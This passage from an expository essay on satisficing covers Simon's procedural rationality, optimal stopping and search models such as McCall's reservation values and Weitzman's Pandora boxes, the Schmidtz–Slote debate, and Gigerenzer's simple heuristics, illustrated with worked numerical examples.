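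Simon's fullest answer to the complaint rests on a distinction between two kinds of rationality, which he draws in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). Behaviour is *substantively rational* when it is appropriate to the agent's goals, given the conditions and constraints the agent faces, and *procedurally rational* when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Suppose someone wants the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals without too many calories. Food prices and nutritional limits determine which diet is substantively rational, however anyone finds it. Whether the method of finding it is procedurally rational depends a great deal on the abilities of the person or machine doing the sums.

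Methods can be better or worse, so there can be norms for them. Simon pointed to computational mathematics, which compares methods by how much computing time they need to solve the same problem, and called it "a normative theory" of procedural rationality. He argued that there is no point in prescribing the best solution to a problem if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of effort. For route planning, he wanted a theory of efficient procedures for finding good routes, in place of a theory of best routes. (His own statement that the best route is out of reach for problems "of any size" has not aged well, as the Korean bars show.)

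Simon had seen the need for such a theory in business. After the Second World War, large American companies invited economists into their offices for a month or more. The economists found that managers needed procedures for expanding production until the last unit cost as much as it earned, not advice to do so. These procedures had to include ways of getting figures such as how much an advertising budget added to sales. The optimising rule defines the right answer, but it too leaves out how to reach it.

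Simon did some of this work himself when he and three colleagues devised a rule for deciding how much a factory should produce in each period, when unsold stock carries over into the next. Solving the general problem exactly would have taken far too much computation, so they assumed that costs followed a quadratic curve. This made the best decision in the model easy to compute and meant that the factory had to forecast only averages. Simon regarded the method as satisficing. He wanted decisions "better than those that would be made without this formal apparatus", and did not claim that they were the best for the real factory.

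This is the most persuasive part of the reply, because the factory rule is precise enough to program and its aim is clear enough to test. But the precision comes from the cost curve and the test from a comparison with the factory's existing decisions, not from the idea of accepting something good enough. The definition of procedural rationality has a similar gap, since "appropriate" deliberation needs explaining as much as a "good enough" option does. Computational mathematics can rank two methods for the diet problem because it holds the problem fixed and counts computing time. Simon had asked for a broader criterion of this kind in 1955.

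Another reason to think that describing people would help designers was that people did some tasks better than machines. In 1976, Simon wrote that every Class A chess player (a strong club player) was far better than any existing chess program, so designers had good reason to study how such players chose their moves. Chess programs have long since overtaken the best human players, and the argument now has to rest on tasks that people still do better than machines.

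The missing aspiration level is easier to defend. An asking price of 97 may suit one seller and be absurd for another, so no general theory could supply the number. But Simon's level depends on the agent's history and environment, and a theory could supply a rule for calculating the level from these. Simon left that rule vague, which this defence does not explain.

The critics may be asking too much in wanting a general framework. In an entry for *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences*, Doyle (1998) saw poor prospects for any single "right" theory of bounded rationality. There are many ways to weaken the ideal of perfect rationality, and some formal results show that they involve trade-offs or cannot give everything one would want. A designer might then need different theories for different jobs, though each would still have to be definite enough to build an agent from.

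### The parallel with utility

A defender of satisficing can also point out that expected utility theory leaves an agent's utilities unspecified, yet few people reject it as a specification for that reason. The defender can then ask why leaving the aspiration level unspecified should be worse.

Expected utility theory and satisficing differ in how much they leave undecided once their inputs are given. Once the cook with the doubtful egg had utilities and probabilities, expected utility theory picked out a single act. An aspiration level of 45 left two acceptable acts, and a level of 50 left none, so the cook needed further rules.

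A utility function records what the agent wants, while an aspiration level usually combines that with a guess about what the agent can get. The seller may know exactly how to weigh money against time and still not know whether to hold out for 97, because that depends on what later buyers will offer. A seller who asks for 97 and one who asks for 90 may want the same things, and one of them may be making a mistake.

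The parallel is much closer when the level is a real requirement. If a forager will die below a certain amount of energy, or a bridge has to carry a certain load, the level is based on what matters and does not depend on a guess about other options. If exceeding the level has no value, every acceptable option is equally good, and the order of search affects only how long the agent takes. Early work on artificial intelligence relied on a similar standard. Russell and Subramanian trace the field's theoretical foundation to John McCarthy's 1958 definition of rationality, under which an agent should take any action that it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. This is close to Simon's 1955 rule, under which an agent looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. McCarthy's definition can serve as a specification because someone has already stated the goals.

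Users often leave part of that unsaid. *Designing Agents*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, warns that a designer cannot fill in the missing parts of a task arbitrarily. In one example, a user asks a trading agent for all the information about resorts that may have unsanitary food practices. Sending back everything the agent could find about every resort might meet the request as worded, but it would be useless to someone planning a holiday.

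Expected utility theory also has practical gaps. Somebody has to choose which acts and states to include, and Savage had no general criteria for this choice. Even with the list complete, Russell and Subramanian hold that perfectly rational agents cannot exist outside trivial environments, because choosing takes time. A chess program that eventually finds the perfect move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They therefore reject perfect rationality as well as satisficing, and propose to require the best program that a given machine can run.

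Their proposal still needs a measure of how well a program does, and for some agents that may be the hardest thing to write down. The Alignment Forum post *aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* calls it "highly speculative" that a safe utility function acceptable to everyone exists, given how long people have disagreed about values. If that is right, the designer of a very capable agent could have an exact theory of how the agent should use a utility function but no such function to give it. People who can't agree on how to score every outcome may still agree on a few outcomes that would be acceptable.

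## The view that satisficing is optimal search once costs are counted

Even critics of satisficing grant that a designer can sometimes calculate the best aspiration level. Many economists build on this point by treating a sensible aspiration level as the solution to an optimisation problem that includes search costs. In their view, a satisficer with the right level is an optimiser facing those costs. Simon did one of these calculations himself in the appendix to his 1955 paper.

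### Simon's appendix

In Simon's example, a house seller sets an acceptance price each day. If any offers exceed it, the seller takes the highest; otherwise the seller keeps the house until the next day. Simon asked which acceptance prices would maximise the expected sale price if the seller knew how probable each offer was on each day. Today's acceptance price should equal what the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offers and setting the best possible prices from tomorrow on, because an offer is worth taking only if it exceeds that amount.

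Today's price therefore depends on tomorrow's, which depends on the next day's. Simon handled this by assuming a final day on which the house is certain to sell and working backwards from it.

Take the seller whose six buyers offer 91, 88, 94, 97, 90 and 99. Suppose the seller knows that there will be six buyers, that each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 100, and that waiting is free. If the seller reaches the sixth buyer, they have to take that offer, which is 90 on average, so 90 is the right acceptance price for the fifth buyer. Half the time the fifth buyer offers more than 90, and those offers average 95. Otherwise the seller goes on to the sixth buyer and gets 90 on average. The seller can therefore expect an average of 92.5 from the last two buyers, so 92.5 is the acceptance price for the fourth buyer. The earlier prices are calculated in the same way.

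| Buyer | Acceptance price | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5 | 91 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 88 |
| 3 | 93.9 | 94 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 97 |
| 5 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 | Any offer | 99 |

The seller refuses the first two offers and sells to the third buyer for 94. Waiting would have brought 97 or 99, but the seller couldn't know that. Under these assumptions the rule brings in 96 on average, and no other rule does better. The acceptance price falls from buyer to buyer, as a satisficing seller's might, but it falls because fewer buyers remain, not because earlier offers were disappointing.

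The method is older than Simon's paper. Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, traces it to a lottery puzzle that the mathematician Arthur Cayley published in 1875. A player draws a ticket, looks at it, and may discard it and draw again, up to a fixed number of draws. With four tickets worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds, a single draw is worth 2.5 pounds on average, and the option to redraw once raises this to about 3.17 pounds.

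### What one more look is worth

Simon's seller had no search costs. The economist George Stigler considered these costs for buyers in *The Economics of Information* (1961). He pointed out that sellers charge different prices even for identical goods. For example, in February 1959, Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for the same model of Chevrolet, after an average amount of haggling. A buyer who wants a low price has to visit several sellers, and each visit takes time.

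In Stigler's simplest example, half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who visits one seller expects to pay $2.50. The lowest price found averages $2.25 after two visits, $2.125 after three, and about $2.06 after four. Each further visit saves half as much as the one before. Stigler's rule is to search until the cost of another visit equals its expected saving. If a visit costs 10 cents, the buyer should make three, because the third saves 12.5 cents and the fourth would save only 6.25.

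This buyer chooses the number of visits in advance, which is wasteful, because someone who finds a price of $2 at the first shop gains nothing from two more visits. It is better to decide after each visit and go on only if the price found is $3, when the next shop offers an even chance of saving a dollar for 10 cents. With plenty of shops, a buyer who follows this rule makes two visits and spends $2.20 on average, including the cost of the visits. The buyer who always makes three visits spends $2.425 on average.

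McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, worked out the step-by-step version for someone looking for a job. Suppose the searcher has an offer worth *r*, and one more look costs *c*. The look is useful only if the new offer, *x*, is worth more than *r*, and the gain is then *x* − *r*. The reservation value is the *r* at which the expected gain exactly covers the cost:

*c* = expected value of max(*x* − *r*, 0)

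A searcher who has been offered less than *r* should look again, and one who has been offered more should stop.

If offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that the next offer beats *r* is 1 − *r*, and an offer that beats it does so by (1 − *r*)/2 on average. The equation becomes *c* = (1 − *r*)²/2. If a look costs 0.02, then (1 − *r*)² is 0.04, and *r* is 0.8. One offer in five exceeds 0.8, so the search takes five looks on average. The accepted offer averages 0.9 and the five looks cost 0.1, so the expected net gain is 0.8. A searcher who fixed the number of looks in advance would do best with six, for an expected net gain of about 0.74.

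The net gain equals the reservation value because, as McMillan and Rothschild (1994) explain in *Search*, a searcher who refuses an offer is back where the search began, so the lowest offer worth taking is worth as much as starting again. Someone who already has a job worth 0.85 therefore shouldn't search at all. McCall used the same comparison to explain why some unemployed people stop looking for work. If searching costs them enough, they can expect less from it than from staying out of work.

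| Cost per look | Reservation value | Average number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.32 | 0.2 | 1.25 |

McCall's searcher satisfices, but the aspiration level now has a justification. Anyone who knows the cost of seeing each offer and the distribution of offers can work out whether a satisficer sets that level too high or too low.

The theory also shows when the threshold should change. McMillan and Rothschild prove that if every look costs the same and every offer comes from the same known distribution, the best threshold stays constant. A run of bad offers is then bad luck, and a seller who lowers the price after every two refusals is mistaken. Lowering the price makes sense if buyers are running out, if waiting is becoming more expensive, or if the refused offers have taught the seller something about the market. Simon's vague principle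 that the level falls when good options are hard to find doesn't distinguish these cases from bad luck.

### Options of different kinds

In McCall's model, the job offers all come from the same source, so the searcher only has to decide when to stop. Often a searcher also has to decide where to look first. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in which a character called Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each box has its own opening cost and its own known probabilities for the prize inside, and Pandora may keep only one prize.

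In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) describes a firm that can develop two new production processes but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. The firm should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, saves more on average and is certain to save something. Weitzman also counts interest and development time, which change the figures but not the order.

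We can see why by calculating a reservation value for each process separately. Alpha's is 70, because a firm that already has a saving of 70 would pay 15 for an even chance of 30 more. Omega's is 140, because a firm that already has a saving of 140 would pay 20 for a one-in-five chance of 100 more. Weitzman proved that the searcher should always try the untried option with the highest reservation value, and stop as soon as the best result so far exceeds the reservation value of every untried option.

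If the firm starts with omega and omega succeeds, it can stop and save the cost of developing alpha. If it starts with alpha, it will go on to develop omega whatever happens, because even alpha's better result of 100 is below 140. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, gives the same explanation for a similar pair of boxes. Starting with omega is worth 78 on average, and starting with alpha is worth 75. The difference of 3 is the expected saving from a one-in-five chance of not having to spend 15 on alpha.

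This settles the order of search, which Simon left open. It also gives another good reason for an aspiration level to fall during a search. The searcher tries the options with the highest reservation values first, so the standard for stopping drops as those options are used up. An option's place in the order doesn't depend on how bad it might turn out to be, because the searcher can always choose something else.

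The rule is practical because a box's reservation value depends only on that box. Pandora therefore doesn't have to compare every possible sequence of openings, which Weitzman called "a combinatoric task of unwieldy proportions". But the rule works only under particular assumptions, including that one box reveals nothing about another and that Pandora can go back to an earlier prize. Weitzman warned that it "does not readily generalize". Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, changed one assumption by letting Pandora take a box without looking inside, as someone might rent a flat unseen. The best order and the best stopping rule can then both change.

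### What the searcher has to know

Simon derived the best acceptance price but explained that a real seller could not use it, because calculating it requires "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of offers on every later day. A seller without this information instead starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it.

How much this matters depends on how wrong the seller's beliefs are. McCall showed that searchers who overestimate the offers they will get search for too long, and those who underestimate them stop too soon. Suppose a searcher believes that offers run from 0 to 1 and holds out for 0.8. If offers really run from 0 to 0.9, the search takes nine looks on average instead of five, and the net gain is 0.67, only slightly less than the 0.71 from the best threshold. But if no offer reaches 0.8, the searcher goes on paying for looks forever. A rule that lowers the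 threshold after many failures would prevent this, so Simon's vague principle has a value that doesn't appear in calculations that assume the distribution is known.

Stigler had the same worry about a buyer in an entirely new market, who would have "no idea of the dispersion of prices" and so no idea how long to search. He left that problem to others, but argued that buyers usually know roughly how much prices vary. For example, people search harder for goods that take up much of their budget, and this narrows the range of prices that sellers of those goods can charge.

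In that argument, prices depend on how other people search, which can make them hard to predict. McMillan and Rothschild describe an example due to the economist Peter Diamond. Every shop pays $1 for an item that every buyer values at $2, and visiting a shop costs each buyer something. If the cheapest shop charges less than $2, it can raise its price by slightly less than the cost of a visit without losing customers, since going elsewhere would save them less than the visit costs. So some shop can gain by charging more until they all charge $2. Each buyer is sensible to stop when another visit would cost more than it saves, but when all buyers do this, searching finds no lower price, however many shops there are. Prices do vary in real markets, where buyers and sellers differ, but a searcher can't treat the spread of prices as fixed.

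Defenders of optimal search can reply that a searcher doesn't have to know the distribution at the start. McCall sketched a searcher who revises beliefs about wages after each offer and adjusts the threshold to match. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, added learning to Weitzman's problem and found that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning rules. This work weakens Simon's objection but doesn't remove it, because the searcher still needs a sensible way to learn from offers.

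Learning during the search can also make any fixed threshold a bad rule. Suppose a traveller knows that in some towns every shop charges $3, while in others half the shops charge $2 and half charge $1. Visiting another shop costs 10 cents. If the first shop charges $3, the traveller should pay it, because every other shop in town will charge the same. If it charges $2, the traveller should keep looking, because the next shop may well charge $1. The best rule therefore accepts $3 and refuses $2, which no aspiration level can do. McMillan and Rothschild note that such cases are easy to construct.

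### The 37 per cent rule

A searcher can sometimes do well with no knowledge of the distribution. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews a known number of applicants one at a time, in random order. The employer can rank the applicants seen so far but has no other measure of how good they are, and can't call back anyone already rejected. Hiring anyone but the best of all the applicants counts as a complete failure.

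Ferguson shows that the best strategy is to automatically reject the first fraction *x* of applicants and then hire the next one who is better than everyone before. To find *x*, suppose the best applicant arrives later, after a fraction *t* of the applicants. The employer will still be looking only if the best of the earlier applicants was among those rejected automatically, and the chance of that is *x*/*t*. Adding this up over all values of *t* from *x* to 1 gives a probability of hiring the best applicant of −*x* ln *x* when there are many applicants. This probability is highest when *x* is 1/e, or about 37%, and it is then also about 37%.

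The employer's aspiration level is the best applicant in the first 37%, so it depends only on applicants the employer has already seen. If the employer can see each applicant's score and also knows how scores are distributed, the chance of success rises to at least 58%. *Bounds in Secretary Problems* puts the chance at 43.5% for an employer who knows that the scores are spread evenly over a range of known width, but not where the range begins.

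The rule is much less useful as general advice than its popularity suggests. In 37% of cases the best applicant is among those rejected automatically, and the employer hires whoever comes last. In the secretary problem, this is no worse than hiring the second-best applicant, but it is a poor result for anyone who cares how good the new employee is. Ferguson complains that people still confuse the secretary problem with search problems like McCall's, where the value of the offer matters.

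Ferguson's example is the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who considered eleven women for a second marriage and chose the fifth. With eleven candidates, the rule is to pass over four and then take the next who is better than all four, so the fifth is the earliest possible choice. But Kepler broke the rule by first going back to propose to the fourth, on the advice of friends. She turned him down because he had waited too long.

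### Settling as part of a larger plan

A searcher can use an aspiration level without having calculated it. Someone else might work out that 0.8 is the right threshold and pass on only that number. The searcher could then make the best possible choices without knowing any probabilities.

For this reason, the philosopher David Schmidtz distinguishes satisficing from optimal search by the agent's reason for stopping in *Rationality within Reason* (1992). On his account, a satisficer stops because an option is good enough, while an optimiser who counts search costs stops because further search isn't worth its cost. The two may stop at the same point, but they need different information to do so. The economists' calculation therefore shows that optimising can explain which aspiration level to have when the costs and probabilities are known, but not that satisficing and optimising are the same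 procedure.

Schmidtz gives a similar explanation for settling in ordinary life, where nobody has done the calculation. A person looking for a house also has a job, a family and friends. The best possible house would be a *local* optimum, the best result for one part of life, and pursuing it could make life as a whole worse. Someone who wants life as a whole to go as well as possible will therefore satisfice about many things. One of Schmidtz's acquaintances listed the features of a desirable house, decided to buy the first house with at least 85% of them, and bought the first one he saw.

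Schmidtz also has some practical advice on when to satisfice. People who know exactly what they want should stop when they find it, while people who don't should set a time limit and take the best option they have seen by then. When the stakes are low, as in choosing toothpaste, even looking for the right moment to stop may be a waste of time. (This threatens a regress, in which one has to decide how long to spend deciding.)

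Tucker reports a consensus among philosophers that someone who doesn't know all the available options may choose the best one they know of, if it is good enough, and cites Philip Pettit, Michael Byron and Henry Richardson as well as Schmidtz. On this view, a person may settle for less than the best in one part of life, but only because of ignorance, cost or some wider aim.

### Turning down something better

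The philosopher Michael Slote rejects the common view that satisficing makes sense only within a larger plan to maximise. In his 1980s lectures *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, he set out to show that rationality doesn't require people to do the best they can for themselves, even when nobody else's interests are involved. His later essay *Two Views of Satisficing* (2004) contrasts the two positions.

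Schmidtz quotes the main examples from Slote's 1989 book, *Beyond Optimizing*. A homeowner who is moving receives a good offer and accepts it at once, although waiting a few days for a higher one would involve no cost or risk. The owner has modest wants, and is neither anxious nor averse to haggling. Another person wants to be a really fine lawyer like her mother, but not the best lawyer she could be. Slote thinks that both are rational and that the explanation doesn't need to involve saving effort. He adds that people who always try to get the most out of a situation suffer anxieties that more casual people avoid.

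Schmidtz answers that the last point supports his view. If constant optimising makes people anxious, a person who wants a good life has a reason to do less of it. Schmidtz also distrusts our intuitions about the homeowner. Accepting a good offer immediately seems sensible because, in real life, buyers change their minds. Even if the story removes that risk, our intuition may still depend on it.

The disagreement is clearest when the owner has both offers at once. Suppose they are $200,000 and $210,000, and the owner finds both satisfactory but prefers the larger. Schmidtz says that the owner can't justify taking $200,000 by calling it satisfactory, because the other offer is satisfactory too: "since this is not a difference, it cannot make a difference either." Whatever makes the larger offer better is a reason to take it. Pettit made the same point in 1984, although he accepts settling when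 the options are unknown.

Slote replies that rational people don't always need a reason for choosing one thing over another. Someone may take a blouse from the wardrobe without being able to say why she chose it over the ones beside it. Schmidtz agrees that she isn't irrational, but says she has chosen, perhaps rationally, not to spend time comparing blouses. The homeowner, by contrast, has already compared the offers and knows which is better.

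Slote could also say that the homeowner values moderation itself. Schmidtz accepts that a person may prefer the more moderate of two options, and that this preference can make choosing it rational. But if the owner prefers the smaller offer, taking it is no longer an example of choosing something worse. To keep the example, Slote has to say that more money would be better for the owner but that this is not a decisive reason to take it. That position about what people have reason to want is coherent, but it is much harder to defend for an owner who does want the extra $10,000. Simon's model does not support it, since the seller in the appendix takes the day's highest offer.

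### When no option is best

Schmidtz's argument depends on the agent recognising that one option is better than another. In some cases, every option has a better alternative. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of EverBetter Wine. The wine improves so quickly that, whatever day the immortal picks, drinking it a day later would be better. Someone who always waited for better wine would never drink any. Schmidtz concludes that it is rational to pick some day, even though no day is the best choice.

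The equation for the reservation value has a similar problem when searching is free. If *c* is 0 and offers fall between 0 and 1, then *r* is 1, so the searcher refuses every offer below the maximum and never stops. Even a tiny cost solves the problem, but without one the searcher has to choose a standard that the equation doesn't provide.

Options can also be impossible to rank. Schmidtz borrows Isaac Levi's example of a person torn between pacifism and patriotism. Going to war may be the best option by patriotic standards and the worst by pacifist ones, and the person may have no further standard for weighing the two ideals. Whichever option the person chooses, nobody can object that the other was clearly better.

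The same is true of the job applicant who wants at least €40,000 and 20 days of holiday but has no idea how much money a day of holiday is worth. For this applicant, one job may pay more and another may offer more holiday without either being better. Optimal search can't supply the aspiration levels, because the expected gain from another look has to be a single number to compare with the cost. Richardson (2004), in *Satisficing: Not Good Enough*, accepts that the need to trade off values with no common measure often rules out optimising, but calls this insight "relatively banal" and distinguishes it from satisficing as a specific strategy.

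However, incomparability doesn't justify every acceptable choice. If the applicant is offered €42,000 with 22 days and €45,000 with 25 days, and the jobs are otherwise the same, the second is better by both standards. Schmidtz's objection to taking the smaller offer for the house then applies to taking the first job, even though that job meets both of the applicant's levels.

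## The view that simple rules do better when probabilities are unknown

McCall's job seeker and Weitzman's firm can calculate when to stop because they know the probabilities. An agent that has to estimate them from a few past cases may get them badly wrong, and the best decision for the wrong probabilities can be a poor one. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that a simple rule is often more accurate in such cases, even when computation is unlimited. If they are right, an agent that could optimise would sometimes do better by satisficing or using a similar rule.

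Artinger and colleagues organise their survey around this claim. They find two traditions of research on satisficing, which both go back to Simon's 1955 paper but have little contact with each other. Researchers in the first study choice under risk. They add an aspiration level to expected utility theory, or derive the level from optimal search as Simon did in that paper's appendix. They can calculate the best choice and compare the satisficer's choice with it, so a satisficer can at most equal the optimiser. Researchers in the second study uncertainty and intractable problems, where nobody can calculate the best choice. They observe the rules that experienced people use and test them against rival methods.

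Gigerenzer calls these rules heuristics, meaning simple decision rules that use only part of the available information. A heuristic is *ecologically rational* to the degree that it suits the environment where the agent uses it. The measure is success, such as profit or accurate prediction, rather than consistency among the agent's choices.

### Take-the-best

Take-the-best is a heuristic for judging which of two options scores higher on something the agent can't observe directly. Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published it in 1996. It works as follows:

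1. Rank the attributes by their *validity*, which is how often an attribute points to the right option when the two options differ on it.
2. Compare the options on the attribute with the highest validity.
3. If they are equal, go to the next attribute.
4. At the first difference, choose the option that the attribute favours and ignore everything else.

Suppose someone wants to guess which of two flats has the higher rent. In past comparisons, a central location had a validity of 80%, a balcony 70%, a lift 65% and a new kitchen 60%. Both flats are central, but only the second has a balcony, so take-the-best picks the second. It would do so even if only the first flat had a lift and a new kitchen.

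The usual statistical alternative is multiple regression, which gives every attribute a weight, chosen to fit past cases as closely as possible, and adds up the weighted attributes. It might pick the first flat, because a lift and a new kitchen together could outweigh a balcony. Regression also allows for overlap between attributes, so if most new kitchens are in buildings with lifts, it avoids counting the same advantage twice, whereas take-the-best measures each attribute's validity separately.

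### A tree for vulnerable banks

A fast-and-frugal tree sorts cases into two classes by asking a few questions in a fixed order. One answer to each question ends the process, and at the last question both answers do. A tree with four yes-or-no questions therefore has five exits, while a full tree that asked all four every time would have sixteen.

*Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), a Bank of England paper, uses such a tree to identify banks at risk of failing. The data cover 116 large banks at the end of 2006, of which 42 failed in the financial crisis over the next three years. (Few of these banks formally defaulted, so "failed" includes banks that needed heavy government support.) The tree asks four questions:

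1. Is the bank's *leverage ratio*, its core capital as a percentage of its total assets, below 4.1%? If so, it gets a red flag.
2. Is its stock-market value below 16.8% of its assets, after weighting the assets by risk? If so, it gets a red flag.
3. Is its *wholesale funding*, which comes mainly from other financial institutions and markets, below $177 billion? If so, it gets a green flag.
4. Are its retail loans more than 1.4 times its retail deposits? If so, it gets a red flag, and otherwise a green one.

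The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7%, so it gets a red flag at the first question. Its stock-market value and its ratio of loans to deposits looked healthy, and a regression might have let them offset the low leverage ratio. The tree doesn't use those measures, and UBS did need rescuing. The American bank Wachovia passes the first two questions but has too much wholesale funding to get a green flag at the third. It gets a green flag at the fourth because its loans were only 1.21 times its deposits. Wachovia failed, partly because of large subprime exposures that none of the questions covers.

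The full tree flags 82% of the banks that failed and 50% of those that survived. These are roughly 34 failures and 37 false alarms, so slightly more than half of the flagged banks survived. The leverage ratio alone flags 74% of the failures and only 35% of the survivors. The tree is the better choice only if the hit rate matters almost twice as much as the false-alarm rate. A regulator might well give it that much weight. A bank could also manipulate a single ratio more easily than four, which favors the tree.

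These figures measure how well the tree fits the banks used to set its cut-offs, not how well it predicts. For a fairer test, the researchers randomly chose 70% of the banks and used them to build trees by computer and to fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of failure. They then tested both methods on the other 30%, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times. The regression did better than the computer-built trees with all four indicators, but the trees tended to do better when the wholesale funding indicator was left out. The hand-built tree slightly outperformed the computer-built ones, but its designers already knew how the crisis had unfolded.

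Artinger and colleagues report that the computer-built tree outperforms the regression and that a tree combining expert judgement with statistics outperforms both. They cite the later journal version by Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), which Gigerenzer co-wrote. The Bank's 2014 results support the more modest conclusion that a tree anyone can follow by hand predicted about as well as a standard statistical model.

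### Which of these rules use an aspiration level

The survey counts most of these heuristics as satisficing because they search through options or attributes and use a threshold to decide when to stop, although the thresholds serve quite different functions.

| Rule | How it decides | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Falling asking price | Takes the first offer that reaches the current price | A price, which falls over time |
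| Elimination by aspects | Takes attributes in order of importance and drops options that fall short, until one is left | A minimum for each attribute |
| Fast-and-frugal tree | Sorts a case at the first question that has an exit for its answer | A cut-off for each attribute |
| Tallying | Counts how many attributes favour an option | A required count, and often a cut-off for each attribute |
| Hiatus rule | Predicts that a customer will buy again if the last purchase was recent enough | A number of days |
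| Take-the-best | Chooses by the first attribute on which two options differ | Any difference above zero |
| 1/*N* | Divides an investment equally among *N* assets | None |

Only the falling price is satisficing in Simon's original sense. Take-the-best compares two options without testing whether either is acceptable. Calling its threshold an aspiration level of zero is a loose use of the term, since any difference meets it. The bank tree does apply standards, but it classifies banks rather than choosing one. The accuracy of these rules is therefore evidence for ignoring information, and only indirectly for settling for an acceptable option. Artinger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested the heuristics on inference problems "for methodological convenience", though most of the rules could also guide choices between things people want.

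### Accuracy contests

In the best-known contest, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared take-the-best with multiple regression on 20 data sets, on subjects from school dropout rates to property prices. Regression was more accurate on the cases used to set its weights, but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases. A later contest on 20 other data sets used a version of take-the-best for attributes with many possible values. This version, which ignores small differences, predicted better than both linear regression and random forests, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

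The hiatus rule comes from marketing. A manager with a limit of 270 days, for example, treats anyone who has bought something in that time as an active customer and everyone else as lost. In 2008, Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim set out to show that a statistical model of customers' purchases was better than this rule, but in data from three industries, the rule predicted new cases as well as the model or better. Artinger, Gigerenzer and two colleagues, including Wangenheim, then tested the rule on 60 data sets from many fields. It was the best single method overall, ahead of logistic regression and random forests that also used the frequency of past purchases and any other available information.

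Simple rules that beat other methods don't always beat them by much. When Thomas Åstebro and Samir Elhedhli used tallying to predict whether new ventures would succeed, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 79% for a linear model. But the simple rules also needed less information than the other methods, and this advantage wasn't counted in most of the comparisons.

### Why ignoring information can help

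Artinger and colleagues explain these results with a standard formula from statistics:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth, averaged over all the samples it might have learned from. *Variance* is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. *Noise* is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

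Suppose a café chain wants to predict average daily sales at a new branch. The true average is 100, daily sales vary around it with a standard deviation of 30, and the chain's other branches average 90. One manager predicts the average of the new branch's sales so far. This method has no bias, and after *n* days its variance is 30²/*n*. A second manager ignores the new branch and always predicts 90, which gives a squared bias of 100 and no variance. A third manager goes halfway between the two predictions. Leaving out noise, which is the same for all three, their average squared errors are:

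| Days of data | Branch's own average | Always 90 | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 225 | 100 | 81 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 25 | 36 | 100 | 34 |

After four days, the manager who ignores the branch's sales does much better than the one who relies on them completely, because four days are too few to show what is typical. Similarly, regression has to estimate a weight for every attribute, and a small sample can make those weights badly wrong. Take-the-best estimates only the direction and order of the attributes, and 1/*N* estimates nothing.

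Under risk, the agent has nothing to estimate, so variance isn't a problem and the only benefit of ignoring information is saved effort. The survey uses this to explain why its two traditions reach opposite conclusions about satisficing.

Simple rules can also have little bias. Suppose the true weights of four yes-or-no attributes are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. Take-the-best checks the attributes in that order and decides by the first one on which two options differ. It then always picks the same option as adding up the weights would. Özgür Şimşek examined 51 real data sets and found that in half of them, linear models and rules that stop at the first difference agreed on 90% of the comparisons.

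The café example also suggests that simple rules should lose their advantage as data accumulate, and they do. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed the house-price data from the 1999 contest and found that take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases but lost to it with 100. Şimşek and Marcus Buckmann found the same pattern across 63 data sets, so whether take-the-best beats regression depends on the sample size.

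Sometimes enough data will never exist. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 1/*N*, which divides the money equally, with methods that estimate the best mix of investments from past returns. With ten years of data, none of these methods was consistently better than 1/*N*. The standard method would need about 250 years of data to do better with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50. The companies and the market would change radically over such periods.

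### Heuristics as extreme assumptions

In the café table, the halfway prediction beats both of the others every time. Parpart and colleagues raise this as a general objection to the claim that less information is better. In their view, regression does badly on small samples because it gives the data too much weight, and the remedy is to reduce that weight rather than discard some of the data.

They use Bayesian models, which combine data with a *prior*, a set of assumptions held before seeing the data. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to change the model's conclusions. Their first model takes the direction of each attribute's effect as given and assumes that its weight is probably small. With a very weak prior, the model is close to ordinary regression. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero and their relative sizes become more equal. In the limit, the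 model weights every attribute equally, which is tallying.

Their second model has to learn the directions from the data, and its prior suppresses information about how attributes overlap. With an infinitely strong prior, the model ignores overlap, and if it also decides by the strongest attribute that separates the options, it becomes take-the-best. On the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, both models predicted best with a prior of intermediate strength. The earlier contests had compared only methods at the two ends of this range and missed the better ones in between.

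This is strong evidence against the idea that ignoring information is itself an advantage. It is weaker evidence against using heuristics, because a forecaster has to choose the strength of the prior before knowing which strength will work best. In the café example, the best compromise depends on how far the new branch's true average is from 90, which the managers are trying to find out. Statisticians usually choose the strength by testing different values on data they have held back. But Artinger and colleagues report that heuristics also beat regressions with this kind of protection against trusting the data too much, especially on small samples.

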